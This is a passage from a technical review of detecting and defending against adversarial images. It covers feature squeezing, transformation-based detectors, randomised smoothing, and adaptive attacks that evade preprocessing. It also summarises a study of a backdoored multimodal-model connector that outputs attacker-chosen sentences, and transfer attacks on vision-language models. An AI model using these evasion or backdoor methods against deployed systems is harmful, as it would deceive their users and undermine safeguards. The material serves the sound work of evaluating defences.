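FGSM, the oldest and simplest of these attacks, was the hardest to detect. On CIFAR-10, the best combination caught only 21% of its images. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because FGSM's perturbations are large. On ImageNet, they were more than four times as long as those of the L2 attack. If a perturbation survives the operation, the network gives the same wrong answer before and after it, so the detector misses the attack.

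The overall detection rate of 86% depends heavily on the choice of attacks. Six of the nine attacks on ImageNet were versions of Carlini-Wagner, and the average for the other three was only 62%. Recent attacks such as SIA, whose perturbations survive many operations, could be even harder to detect.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are adversarial. At the ImageNet rates, the detector would catch 86 of them and also flag about 825 clean images, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, to match a competing detector, the detection rate fell from 84.5% to 61.9%.

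Feature squeezing stops the attack that hides a black-and-white picture in an almost uniform grey image. One copy appears grey and the other shows the hidden picture, so the network's outputs differ. However, an attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that gets a wrong label and also keeps the distance between the two outputs low.

### Choosing the operations for each image

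In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) chose the strength of rounding and smoothing separately for each image. They found that a perturbation had to be at least 50 times stronger to fool a network on a handwritten digit than on a colour photograph. A digit can also tolerate much coarser rounding, but blurring may destroy its thin strokes.

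To tell simple images from complex ones, they used entropy. If a share s_i of the pixels has the value i, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i s_i\log_2 s_i$$

An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that uses all 256 values equally often has 8. The detector divides the range of pixel values into two, four or six intervals, with more for images with higher entropy. It smooths the image only if the entropy is above 5. Six equal intervals are each about 43 levels wide, so the detector rounds even complex photographs more coarsely than 3-bit quantisation would.

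The detector then compares the two labels and raises an alarm if they differ. It needs no threshold, but the defender can't adjust the false-alarm rate, which feature squeezing allows. A large change in probability also raises no alarm if the label stays the same.

Liang and colleagues tested the detector on 21,673 adversarial images made with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks. It caught 95.00% of them, and 97.81% of the images it flagged were adversarial. The second figure depends on how many clean images were in the test and would be lower where attacks are rare. When attackers knew about the detector, 67.37% of their attempts succeeded.

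*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, objects that the method is limited to very small perturbations and needs more testing against iterative attacks. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are iterative, but their minimal perturbations are easy to disturb. The objection is therefore fair for iterative attacks that don't minimise the perturbation, such as PGD.

### Rotation, shifts and images built to survive them

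A small rotation can reveal many attacks. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) reports that a detector based on rotations of 0.5° correctly identified 79.3% of adversarial images and 97% of clean ones. On a 224-pixel image, this rotation moves the average pixel by about three-quarters of a pixel. At some other angles, the network's confidence changed no more for adversarial images than for clean ones, and the detector was less accurate.

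Another approach is to rotate the image several times and train a second classifier on the resulting predictions. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method's developers claimed nearly 99% accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Liu and colleagues tested FGSM, its iterated version and Carlini-Wagner, and found no single operation that detected all the attacks reliably. They therefore trained a network on the scores from nine operations. This improved detection but required adversarial images for training, whereas a threshold can be set using only clean images.

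*Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting* (Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo, 2021) compares ten operations on ImageNet photographs, including rotations of up to 25°, diagonal shifts of up to 45 pixels, mirroring, blur, rounding to between 4 and 7 bits, and random noise. Its detector runs each image through three networks and raises an alarm if at least two flag it as suspicious.

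They measured the difference between outputs with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which weighs changes in probability by their ratio:

$$D=\max\big\{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big\},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Swapping p and q changes the divergence, so the larger of the two values was used. For example, when p = (0.99, 0.01) and q = (0.5, 0.5), the values are about 0.64 and 1.61.

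Against ordinary attacks, the detector worked very well with most operations. Shifts, mirroring and noise were consistently among the best, while rotation and rounding did worse. Rotation may have done worse because it also disturbs the networks' outputs for clean photographs, which would require a higher threshold. Networks are often trained on mirrored and shifted images, which would keep their clean outputs stable under those operations. Nesti and colleagues also expect the results to depend on how a network was trained.

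They then built adversarial images to survive the operations. The attacker chooses a wrong class t and looks for a perturbation r that minimises

$$L\big(f(x+r),t\big)+\sum_j L\big(f(g_j(x+r;\theta_j)),t\big)+k\lVert r\rVert_2^2$$

Here L is small when the network chooses t, each g_j is an operation with a randomly drawn strength θ_j, and k controls how much the size of the perturbation counts. Nesti and colleagues used only shifts, blur and noise, but the images became harder to detect with all ten operations. Noise remained one of the better choices, though it caught every attack only when the detector also flagged about half of the clean images.

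They also tested existing methods on a single network, Inception-v4:

| Method | Carlini-Wagner images detected | Surviving images detected | False alarms, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 98.6% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Swapping nearby pixels | 98.2% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| Swapping pixels, then denoising | 98.6% | 4.8% | 11.1% |
| JPEG compression | 99.2% | 4.3% | 14.9% |
| Noise with a defence perturbation | 95.4% | 94.4% | 8.0% |

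The first four methods flagged clean images more often than the specially built adversarial ones. The attacker had optimised the adversarial images to get the same answer under many operations, so their outputs were more stable than those for ordinary photographs.

The last method, which Nesti and colleagues developed, uses a fixed pattern called a defence perturbation to make adversarial images that withstand the operations sensitive to them again. The detector adds the pattern to every image and checks whether the output changes, then applies a further operation such as noise and checks again. Attackers who computed a similar pattern from other images still failed to evade the detector. However, the pattern or the data used to compute it must stay secret, because an attacker who had the pattern could include it when optimising an adversarial image.

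### Screening images for vision-language models

A recent detector applies the same idea to models that describe pictures. Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, make ten altered copies of each image by cropping it, hiding some pixels, blurring it with a Gaussian kernel or compressing it as a JPEG. The model's image encoder turns the original x and each copy T_k(x) into a list of features, z. The image is suspicious if the average similarity between them is too low:

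$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{sim}\big(z(x),z(T_k(x))\big)<\tau,\qquad K=10$$

The threshold τ is set so that about 5% of clean images fall below it. For a suspicious image, the model writes captions for the original and all ten copies. If the captions agree, the system keeps the original caption. If they differ, a separate language model writes a new caption from the details that most of the captions share.

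Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on 1,000 photographs with three vision-language models and three attacks. It correctly classified 93% to 96% of the clean images and 91.2% to 99.9% of the adversarial ones. They report that most of the missed attacks had barely changed the caption. One attack lowered the similarity between LLaVA's captions and human ones from 0.722 to 0.268, and VALD raised it back to 0.716.

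When 95% of the images were clean, only about 57% of the alarms were correct. In a set of 1,000 images, a detector that catches all 50 adversarial images and flags 4% of the 950 clean ones raises 50 correct alarms and 38 false ones. In VALD, however, a false alarm mainly causes a delay, because the user still gets a caption. An image that passes the first check takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 without a defence, and one that goes through every stage takes 22.9. With 95% clean images, the average was 3.8 seconds.

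The choice of operations matters here too. One of the attacks, M-Attack, crops the image while it computes the perturbation. When VALD used only crops, the caption score under this attack was 0.359, the same as with no defence. With only blur it was 0.707, higher than the 0.673 for the full mixture. Kadvil and colleagues prefer the mixture because a defender does not know which operations an attacker has prepared for. They did not test an attack designed against VALD.

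A threshold also has to suit the images the system receives. With the threshold from the first set of photographs, VALD still caught nearly all attacks in a second dataset but flagged more clean images.

### The proposal for small networks

Mukta and colleagues recommend detection for EfficientNetB0, the small network on which their operations restored almost no attacked images. They propose the same rule as feature squeezing, which is to compute the L1 distance between the network's outputs for the original and transformed images and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

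For each of 14 settings, they subtracted the recovery rate from the loss of accuracy on clean images. They call this difference the detection signal and report an average of 24.1 points, although their individual results average about 23. They conclude that preprocessing changes the outputs for clean images but leaves those for adversarial images largely unchanged.

An operation with a low recovery rate may still detect attacks, because the recovery rate counts only images that return to the correct class. If an image's label changes from gibbon to lemur and both are wrong, the model's output has changed a lot even though the image hasn't recovered. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet results, 5-bit rounding restored only 18% of the L0 images aimed at the least likely class, but the detector caught all of them. Among iterated FGSM images, rounding restored none and the detector caught 2%.

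If the outputs for attacked images did stay the same, the proposed rule would fail. Attacked images would have distances close to 0, while many clean images would have large ones, so nearly all alarms would be false. Reversing the rule to flag images whose output stays the same would not help much, because even the most disruptive setting left more than half of the clean images with the correct label, and many of these could trigger false alarms.

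The rule could work if attacked images moved from one wrong class to another, but Mukta and colleagues did not measure the distances. In that case, the loss of accuracy on clean images would be a disadvantage because it would require a higher threshold, yet it counts as an advantage in their gap. For example, replacing every image with a uniform grey square would produce a gap of almost 100 points, since the network would get nearly all clean images wrong and recover almost no attacked ones. But the grey square would be useless for detection because every transformed copy would be identical.

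Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing for ImageNet on MobileNet, which has depthwise-separable convolutions. Yet Mukta and colleagues also say that earlier researchers had tested it only on residual networks, and present their own results as the first evidence that detection works better on networks with depthwise-separable convolutions. The only attack they tried was FGSM, which was the hardest attack to detect in Xu and colleagues' tests on MobileNet, with a detection rate of 43%.

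They acknowledge that the proposal still needs a calibrated threshold and a full comparison of detection and false-alarm rates. They have already done most of the work for a first test by running EfficientNetB0 on clean and attacked images, with and without each operation. They would still need to rule out a scaling fault in the attacked images, then compute the distances and check whether they are larger for attacked images than for clean ones.

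## Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attacker treats the preprocessing as the first layer of the network and computes gradients through both the preprocessing T and the model f, back to the pixels of the original image x. Blur and rotation have exact gradients. Quantisation has no useful gradient because it rounds pixel values, so attackers substitute an approximation.

### Gradients through each operation

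A blur is a fixed weighted average, so a matrix G can represent it, with one row of kernel weights for each output pixel. If g is the gradient with respect to the blurred pixels that the network receives, the gradient with respect to the original pixels is

$$\nabla_x J(f(Gx),y)=G^{\top}g$$

The kernel is symmetric, so away from the image borders Gᵀ is the same blur as G. In effect, the attacker blurs the gradient before taking its signs. This produces a coarser perturbation, which the defender's blur weakens less.

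Rotation by a known angle is also multiplication by a fixed matrix, R, because bilinear interpolation makes each new pixel a weighted average of four old ones. During backpropagation, each of those four pixels receives the new pixel's gradient multiplied by its weight. The result, Rᵀg, is the gradient g rotated back to the original orientation. Standard deep-learning software does both calculations automatically.

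If the defender draws the angle θ at random, the attacker can't know which rotation to prepare for. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation for this situation. The attacker optimises the average over all possible draws, whose gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[J(f(R_\theta(x+\delta)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\delta J(f(R_\theta(x+\delta)),y)\big]$$

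At each step, the attacker draws a few rotation angles, computes a gradient for each and follows the average gradient. Using 20 angles per step takes about 20 times as much computation as using one. The attacker needs to know the range of angles the defender draws from, but not which angle the defender will draw.

Rounding is harder because its output stays constant between thresholds and jumps at them. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere. Someone who runs ordinary PGD through a quantiser gets a gradient of zero for every pixel, and could easily mistake the failed attack for a successful defence. The straight-through estimator avoids this by rounding the image on the way forward and ignoring the rounding on the way back:

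$$\nabla_x J(f(Q(x)),y)\approx\nabla_z J(f(z),y)\Big|_{z=Q(x)}$$

The estimator doesn't distinguish between values that will cross a rounding threshold and those that won't, so the attacker changes both. Changing the values that don't cross a threshold is unnecessary but doesn't weaken the attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* generalises this to any step without a useful gradient, in a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker finds a differentiable function that approximates the step and uses it only in the backward pass. Using the approximation in both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. Because the approximate gradients are slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps.

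These attacks require little programming. *advertorch v0.1* (2019), a toolbox for testing defences, includes a wrapper that lets users replace the backward pass of any preprocessing step by writing one line of code. The identity approximation is also common in attacks on diffusion-based defences, according to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), because computing exact gradients through a diffusion model takes a lot of time and memory.

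### The worst case for a linear model

In a linear model with the score w·x, a perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ. The shift is largest when every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$$

If the defender blurs the image first, the score becomes w·Gx, which equals (Gᵀw)·x. This is another linear model with blurred weights, and its worst shift is ε‖Gᵀw‖₁. Apart from effects at the borders, this can't exceed the worst shift without blurring, ε‖w‖₁, because averaging can cancel weights of opposite sign but can't increase the sum of their absolute values. Blurring nearly removes weights that alternate from pixel to pixel and leaves large patches of equal weights unchanged.

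The table applies this to the first section's example, a 224-pixel colour image with a budget of 3/255 and weights with an average magnitude of 0.01. The calculation assumes that the weights are normally distributed and unrelated from pixel to pixel.

| Operation | Shift, oblivious attacker | Shift, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Blur, σ = 1 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Blur, σ = 3, 9×9 kernel | 0.4 | 2.1 |
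| Horizontal flip | about 0.05 | 17.7 |
| Rotation by a fixed 1° | 1.2 | about 12 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 17.7 on average | 17.7 on average |

Flips and 90° turns only rearrange the weights, so they leave ‖w‖₁ unchanged and give no protection once the attacker knows about them. A fixed rotation by any other angle still gives a little protection because interpolation also blurs the image. The deliberate blurs give much more, although an attack that takes the wider blur into account is five times as effective as one that doesn't.

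Rounding does not change the average shift or the best perturbation. But an adaptive attacker can make the attack much harder to see by leaving alone the 92% of values that would not cross a rounding threshold. This keeps the shift the same and raises the PSNR between the original and attacked images from 38.6 to about 49 dB.

A random rotation limits the attacker more than a fixed one, because a single perturbation has to work at every angle. The largest average shift is

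$$\varepsilon\,\big\lVert\mathbb{E}_\theta[R_\theta^{\top}w]\big\rVert_1$$

which averages the weights along arcs around the centre. With angles of up to 15° either way, a pixel 60 pixels from the centre sweeps an arc 31 pixels long. If the weights along it are unrelated, their average is about 1/√31, or 18%, of their usual size.

Reducing the largest shift an attacker can cause helps only if the score of a clean image shrinks less than that shift does. Blurring changes the clean score from w·x to (Gᵀw)·x. Natural images consist mainly of coarse patterns, so this score may shrink less. But if the model relied on fine detail to tell two classes apart, the blur removes that information too.

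### What carries over to deep networks

Some of these results hold for any network. A flip P turns the set of permitted perturbations into itself, so

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(f(P(x+\delta)),y)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(f(Px+\delta),y)$$

Attacking a system that flips its input is therefore the same as attacking the undefended network on a mirrored photograph. DINOv2 classified nearly a third of the attacked photographs correctly after a horizontal flip, but only because PGD had ignored the flip. Without the flip, the model classified none of them correctly, and there is no reason to expect mirrored photographs to be harder to attack.

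A blurred perturbation stays within the budget, because an average of values between −ε and ε is also in that range. Blurring therefore only narrows the set of perturbations that can reach the network. Rounding can turn a change of 3 in a pixel's value into a change of 36, which is more than the budget would let the attacker make directly to the network's input, so it may make some images easier to attack than they would be without a defence.

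The linear model can't predict how much protection blur gives a real network, because that depends on how sensitive the network is to the coarse patterns that remain after blurring. Yin and colleagues found ordinary networks sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and Guo, Frank and Weinberger fooled one such network on every image using only patterns that take at least 16 pixels to repeat. Real weights are also related from pixel to pixel, so the figures of 5.0 and 2.1 are probably too favourable to the defender.

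### Early attacks on feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues' feature squeezing was among the first of these defences to face adaptive attackers. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues attacked its rounding and median filtering separately, then the detector that combined them. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, their optimiser looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

After each step of the search, the attack rounded the current image and checked whether the network misclassified it, without computing gradients through the rounding. It repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked. For the median filter, the attack added the filter to the network and ran the optimiser on the two together.

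The table gives their average L2 distortions, with the equivalent typical change per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

| Dataset | Operation | Attacks that succeeded | L2 distortion | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | 0.214 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rounding to 3 bits | 100% | 0.945 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median | 100% | 0.205 | 0.9 |
| MNIST | None | 100% | 1.38 | 13 |
| MNIST | Rounding to 1 bit | 100% | 3.86 | 35 |
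| MNIST | Rounding to 2 bits | 99% | 1.69 | 15 |
| MNIST | 3×3 median | 100% | 1.29 | 12 |
| MNIST | 5×5 median | 100% | 0.612 | 5.6 |

The median filters gave no protection. The 5×5 filter halved the distortion an attacker needed on MNIST, perhaps because it had already removed part of the digits' thin strokes. Rounding to 3 bits on CIFAR-10 forced the attacker to make changes more than four times as large, but He and colleagues still considered them imperceptible.

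This test had no fixed perturbation budget, so a success rate of 100% only means that a fairly small perturbation existed for every image. The typical change of 4.4 levels is above the limit of 3 used in some recent tests, and 3-bit rounding might have protected some of the images at that limit. However, the search did not use gradients through the rounding, so a better attack might have needed smaller changes. The samples were also small, with at most 100 images from each dataset.

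The combined detector was not much harder to evade than rounding alone. Warren He and colleagues found the same for three detectors that different researchers had designed independently. Evading all three took almost no more distortion than evading the strongest one, and images built to evade one detector often evaded others. Warren He's team attributes the failure of such combinations to weaknesses that the components share.

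In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) evaded the combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running existing attacks at stronger settings, with little visible distortion. Detection rates in the original tests had been high partly because the adversarial images only just crossed the decision boundary.

### Obfuscated gradients and random transformations

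In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as able to withstand attackers with full knowledge. Seven worked mainly by making gradients hard to use. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the original papers' perturbation limits.

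"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three ways a defence can spoil a gradient. Non-differentiable steps such as rounding "shatter" it, random transformations make it vary from one run to the next, and very deep computations make it vanish or explode. The paper's attacks used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against the first and expectation over transformation against the second.

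Three of the defeated defences appeared in earlier sections:

| Defence | Dataset | Perturbation limit | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (Buckman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value, about 8 levels | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.031 per value, about 8 levels | 0% |
| Crops, quilting and related operations (Guo, Rana and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.005 on average, about 1.3 levels | 0% |

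The result for random resizing and padding is evidence against the argument that 12,528 possible patterns are too many to prepare for. Xie and colleagues' attack, which used 21 fixed patterns, had left accuracy at 41% or more. An attack that drew new patterns at every step reduced accuracy to zero, although at a larger perturbation limit than in some of their tests. The thermometer result is for the encoding alone, although its developers had proposed combining it with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, used by itself, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same limit.

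In a later review, Wiyatno and colleagues list bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation and quilting as defences that an attacker can get around by treating the preprocessing as the identity function.

Athalye and colleagues measured how well a single perturbation can survive rotation. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, picked a wrong target class at random for each, and optimised the perturbation over rotations of up to 22.5° either way, together with random shifts, scaling, brightness changes and noise. They then tested each altered image under 1,000 new random transformations. On average, the network Inception-v3 classified these images as the target class 96.4% of the time and as the correct class 0.9% of the time. It classified the original photographs correctly 70.0% of the time.

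The method also worked on a physical object. The network classified a 3D-printed turtle with an optimised surface pattern as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, and as a turtle in only two. Lu and colleagues had asked a year earlier whether a perturbation could work from most viewpoints, and this result clearly showed that one could.

These tests penalised visible changes but set no strict limit on how much each pixel could change, and some of the perturbations were noticeable. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of transformations. Their results rule out random rotation as a general defence, but don't show how accurate a classifier using it would remain if the attack could change each pixel by at most 3/255.

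*Obfuscated Gradients* also lists ways to tell whether an attack has searched properly. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and many small steps should beat one large step. Attacks should succeed more often when they are allowed to change the image more, and always succeed when the change is unlimited. Random guessing should not find adversarial images where gradients find none. If a test result doesn't fit one of these expectations, the defence's high accuracy is probably due to a weak attack.

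### The informed attack on dithering

Belousov and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that an operation that needs little computation can withstand an attacker who knows about it. With their defence, three-level dithering followed by a blur, the classifier had labelled 79.55% of photographs correctly under SIA. Their "informed" attack quantised the image and used a straight-through estimator to pass the gradient back. They varied the number of levels the attacker used, and quantised either at every step or with a probability of one half at each step. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent.

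| How often the attacker quantised | 3 levels | 6 levels | 9 levels | 12 levels | 15 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the time | 81.00 | 79.29 | 78.90 | 77.33 | 77.98 |
| At every step | 89.91 | 86.37 | 83.22 | 79.95 | 79.03 |

The worst result for the defence was 77.33%, a loss of 2.2 points, or 17 of the 763 photographs. The segmentation score fell from 64.58 to 63.15. Belousov and colleagues conclude that the defence remains effective under worst-case conditions.

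That conclusion is too strong. In five of the ten settings, the attack that took the defence into account left accuracy higher than the attack that ignored it. An attacker who simulated the defender's three levels at every step reduced accuracy only to 89.91%, from 90.83% on clean images. Someone who knows the defence can always use the perturbation from the attack that ignores it, so a weaker result means that the search failed. Such a result is one of the warning signs from 2018.

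Quantising at every step also made the attack nearly useless against the undefended model, which classified 91.61% of the images correctly, compared with 0.39% without that quantisation. Belousov and colleagues think constant quantisation constrains the estimated gradients too much. More steps might have helped. Their standard attack took 50 steps, and they mention no increase for the informed version. The attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients* ran until they stopped improving, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

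The larger problem is the blur. As described, the informed attack simulates the quantisation but not the blur that follows it, even though the blur has an exact gradient. The results fit this omission:

| Defence | Oblivious SIA | Informed SIA | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dithering, K = 3 | 75.23 | 69.33 | 5.9 |
| Dithering, K = 4 | 55.44 | 45.87 | 9.6 |
| Dithering, K = 3, then blur | 79.55 | 77.33 | 2.2 |
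| Dithering, K = 4, then blur | 77.72 | 75.62 | 2.1 |
| Blur alone | 69.72 | 67.37 | 2.4 |

The attack gained most when quantisation was the only defence, and little when there was a blur that it was not designed to handle. Belousov and colleagues interpret the small losses as a sign that the blur acts as a second line of defence, but the losses could equally be small because the attack did not account for the blur. When blur was the only defence, the attack was not adaptive.

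A full test would apply the dithering and blur in the forward pass, then blur the gradient in the backward pass and pass it through the dithering unchanged. A simpler attack would ignore the dithering and optimise through the blur alone. Blurring a dithered image gives almost the same picture as blurring the original, so a perturbation that survives the blur should usually survive both. With three quantisation levels, some rounding noise remains after the blur, so the attacker could average over slightly noisy copies of the image.

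The outcome of an adaptive attack is hard to predict. This blur reduces an unstructured perturbation of 3 levels to about 0.4, so the attacker would have to rely on coarse patterns and might not succeed on every photograph. But the defence would keep an accuracy of at most 77.33%.

### Two studies that optimised through preprocessing

Multimodal language models often use a small component, called a connector, to translate image features for the language model. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, considered an attacker who publishes a tampered connector that makes the model produce a sentence the attacker chose when image features fall in a certain region. The attacker then perturbs an ordinary image so that its features reach this region.

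Several operations were tested as preprocessing steps for the model, first against perturbations computed without taking them into account and then against perturbations optimised through them. The second set of attacks used exact gradients for blur, a straight-through estimator for rounding and a differentiable approximation for JPEG. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Operation | Oblivious attacker | Adaptive attacker |
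|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Blur, σ = 1 | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Blur, σ = 1.5 | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.0% | 82.5% |

Rounding to 4 bits and blurring with σ = 1 were perfect defences in the oblivious tests but almost useless against an attacker who knew about them. JPEG compression did slightly better against such an attacker, perhaps because its approximation is less accurate. Blur damaged captions of clean images the most, although the losses were small.

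The attacker had two large advantages in this test. The tampered connector already contained a target region that was easy to reach, and the perturbation budget was 32/255, more than ten times Belousov and colleagues' budget. Blurring with σ = 1 reduces an unstructured perturbation of 32 levels to about 9. Rounding to 4 bits leaves values 17 levels apart, so the attacker could move every value by at least one rounding step. The study is strong evidence that results from oblivious attacks can mislead, but it can't show how well these operations defend against a budget of 3/255.

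Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested a weaker attacker with no access to the target model. They computed perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on three publicly available image encoders and sent the images to four other models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. An attack succeeded if the model's caption was close enough in meaning to a text the attacker had chosen. Their own method, SAGA, concentrates the changes on the parts of an image that get the most attention from a vision-language model.

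To make the attacks more resistant to preprocessing, they optimised over randomly transformed copies of the image. These are the average success rates for the four models:

| Attack | No blur | Blur | Blur, attack optimised over random transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39% | 35% | 35% |
| FOA-Attack | about 40% | 36% | 46% |
| SAGA | about 50% | 41% | 51% |

Blur reduced SAGA's success rate by about 9 points, and adding random transformations to the attack restored it. The transformations did not make M-Attack more successful, possibly because it already crops images at random while computing the perturbation.

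The gain for the other two attacks may come mostly from averaging over transformed images, which often helps perturbations transfer to other models, whether or not the images are blurred. FOA-Attack did better with both blur and averaging than with neither. Testing the new perturbations without blur would separate the two effects. Kwak and colleagues don't state how wide the blur was.

In the connector study, the attacker had an exact copy of the image encoder and knew the preprocessing, and the attack regained almost all of its lost success. In the second study, the attacker knew neither the target model nor how it processed images internally, and accounting for the defence made the attack modestly more successful. A blur may therefore protect a company that keeps its model private better than it protects someone who uses an encoder such as DINOv2, whose weights anyone can download.

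### Preprocessing combined with adversarial training

Feng and colleagues make the best case for combining blur and quantisation. They trained networks on adversarial images processed by their adaptive blur and per-image codebook, then attacked the complete system. Their attack used exact gradients for the blur, assuming that the kernel chosen at each pixel stays the same, and treated quantisation as the identity. The table gives accuracy under attack with an L2 limit.

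| Dataset | Adversarial training alone | With per-image codebook | With blur and codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.15% | 29.45% | 38.46% |
| RESISC45 (aerial photographs) | 12.09% | 30.80% | 52.44% |

On RESISC45, adding the blur contributed more than the codebook. When the attack could change each pixel only by a limited amount, the codebook alone made little difference, but the full method raised accuracy from 43.89% to 53.33% on RESISC45 and from 75.97% to 80.71% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

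The identity approximation leaves out the attacker's influence on the codebook, so a better attack might reduce these gains. To check, Feng and colleagues ran Square Attack, which tries out changes using only the model's output, so it can't fail because of poor gradients. The pattern of results didn't change significantly. However, the defence requires adversarial training, which users of a frozen foundation model can't do.

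### Why Gaussian blur is not randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a different defence from Gaussian blur, despite the similar name. The defender adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the class with the most votes. This doesn't average neighbouring pixels as blur does, and its parameter σ is the strength of the noise, not the width of a kernel.

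Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the winning class receives a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee holds for every attacker, including one who knows the whole system. In practice, the defender estimates p from a limited number of copies, so there is a small, known chance of error.

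The proof works because noisy copies of the original and attacked images come from overlapping distributions. If the perturbation is small compared with the noise, the copies are almost indistinguishable, so the votes can't differ much. Blurring creates no such overlap because it is deterministic and turns the two images into two different pictures. Voting over random rotations doesn't create it either, because the attacked image differs from the original at every angle.

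The guaranteed distance is short compared with the perturbations in the attacks described above. With noise of σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 64 levels) and 90% of the votes, r is 0.32. A perturbation of 3 levels in every value of a 224-pixel colour image has a length of about 4.6. A perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly over the same image changes each value by only about a fifth of a level.
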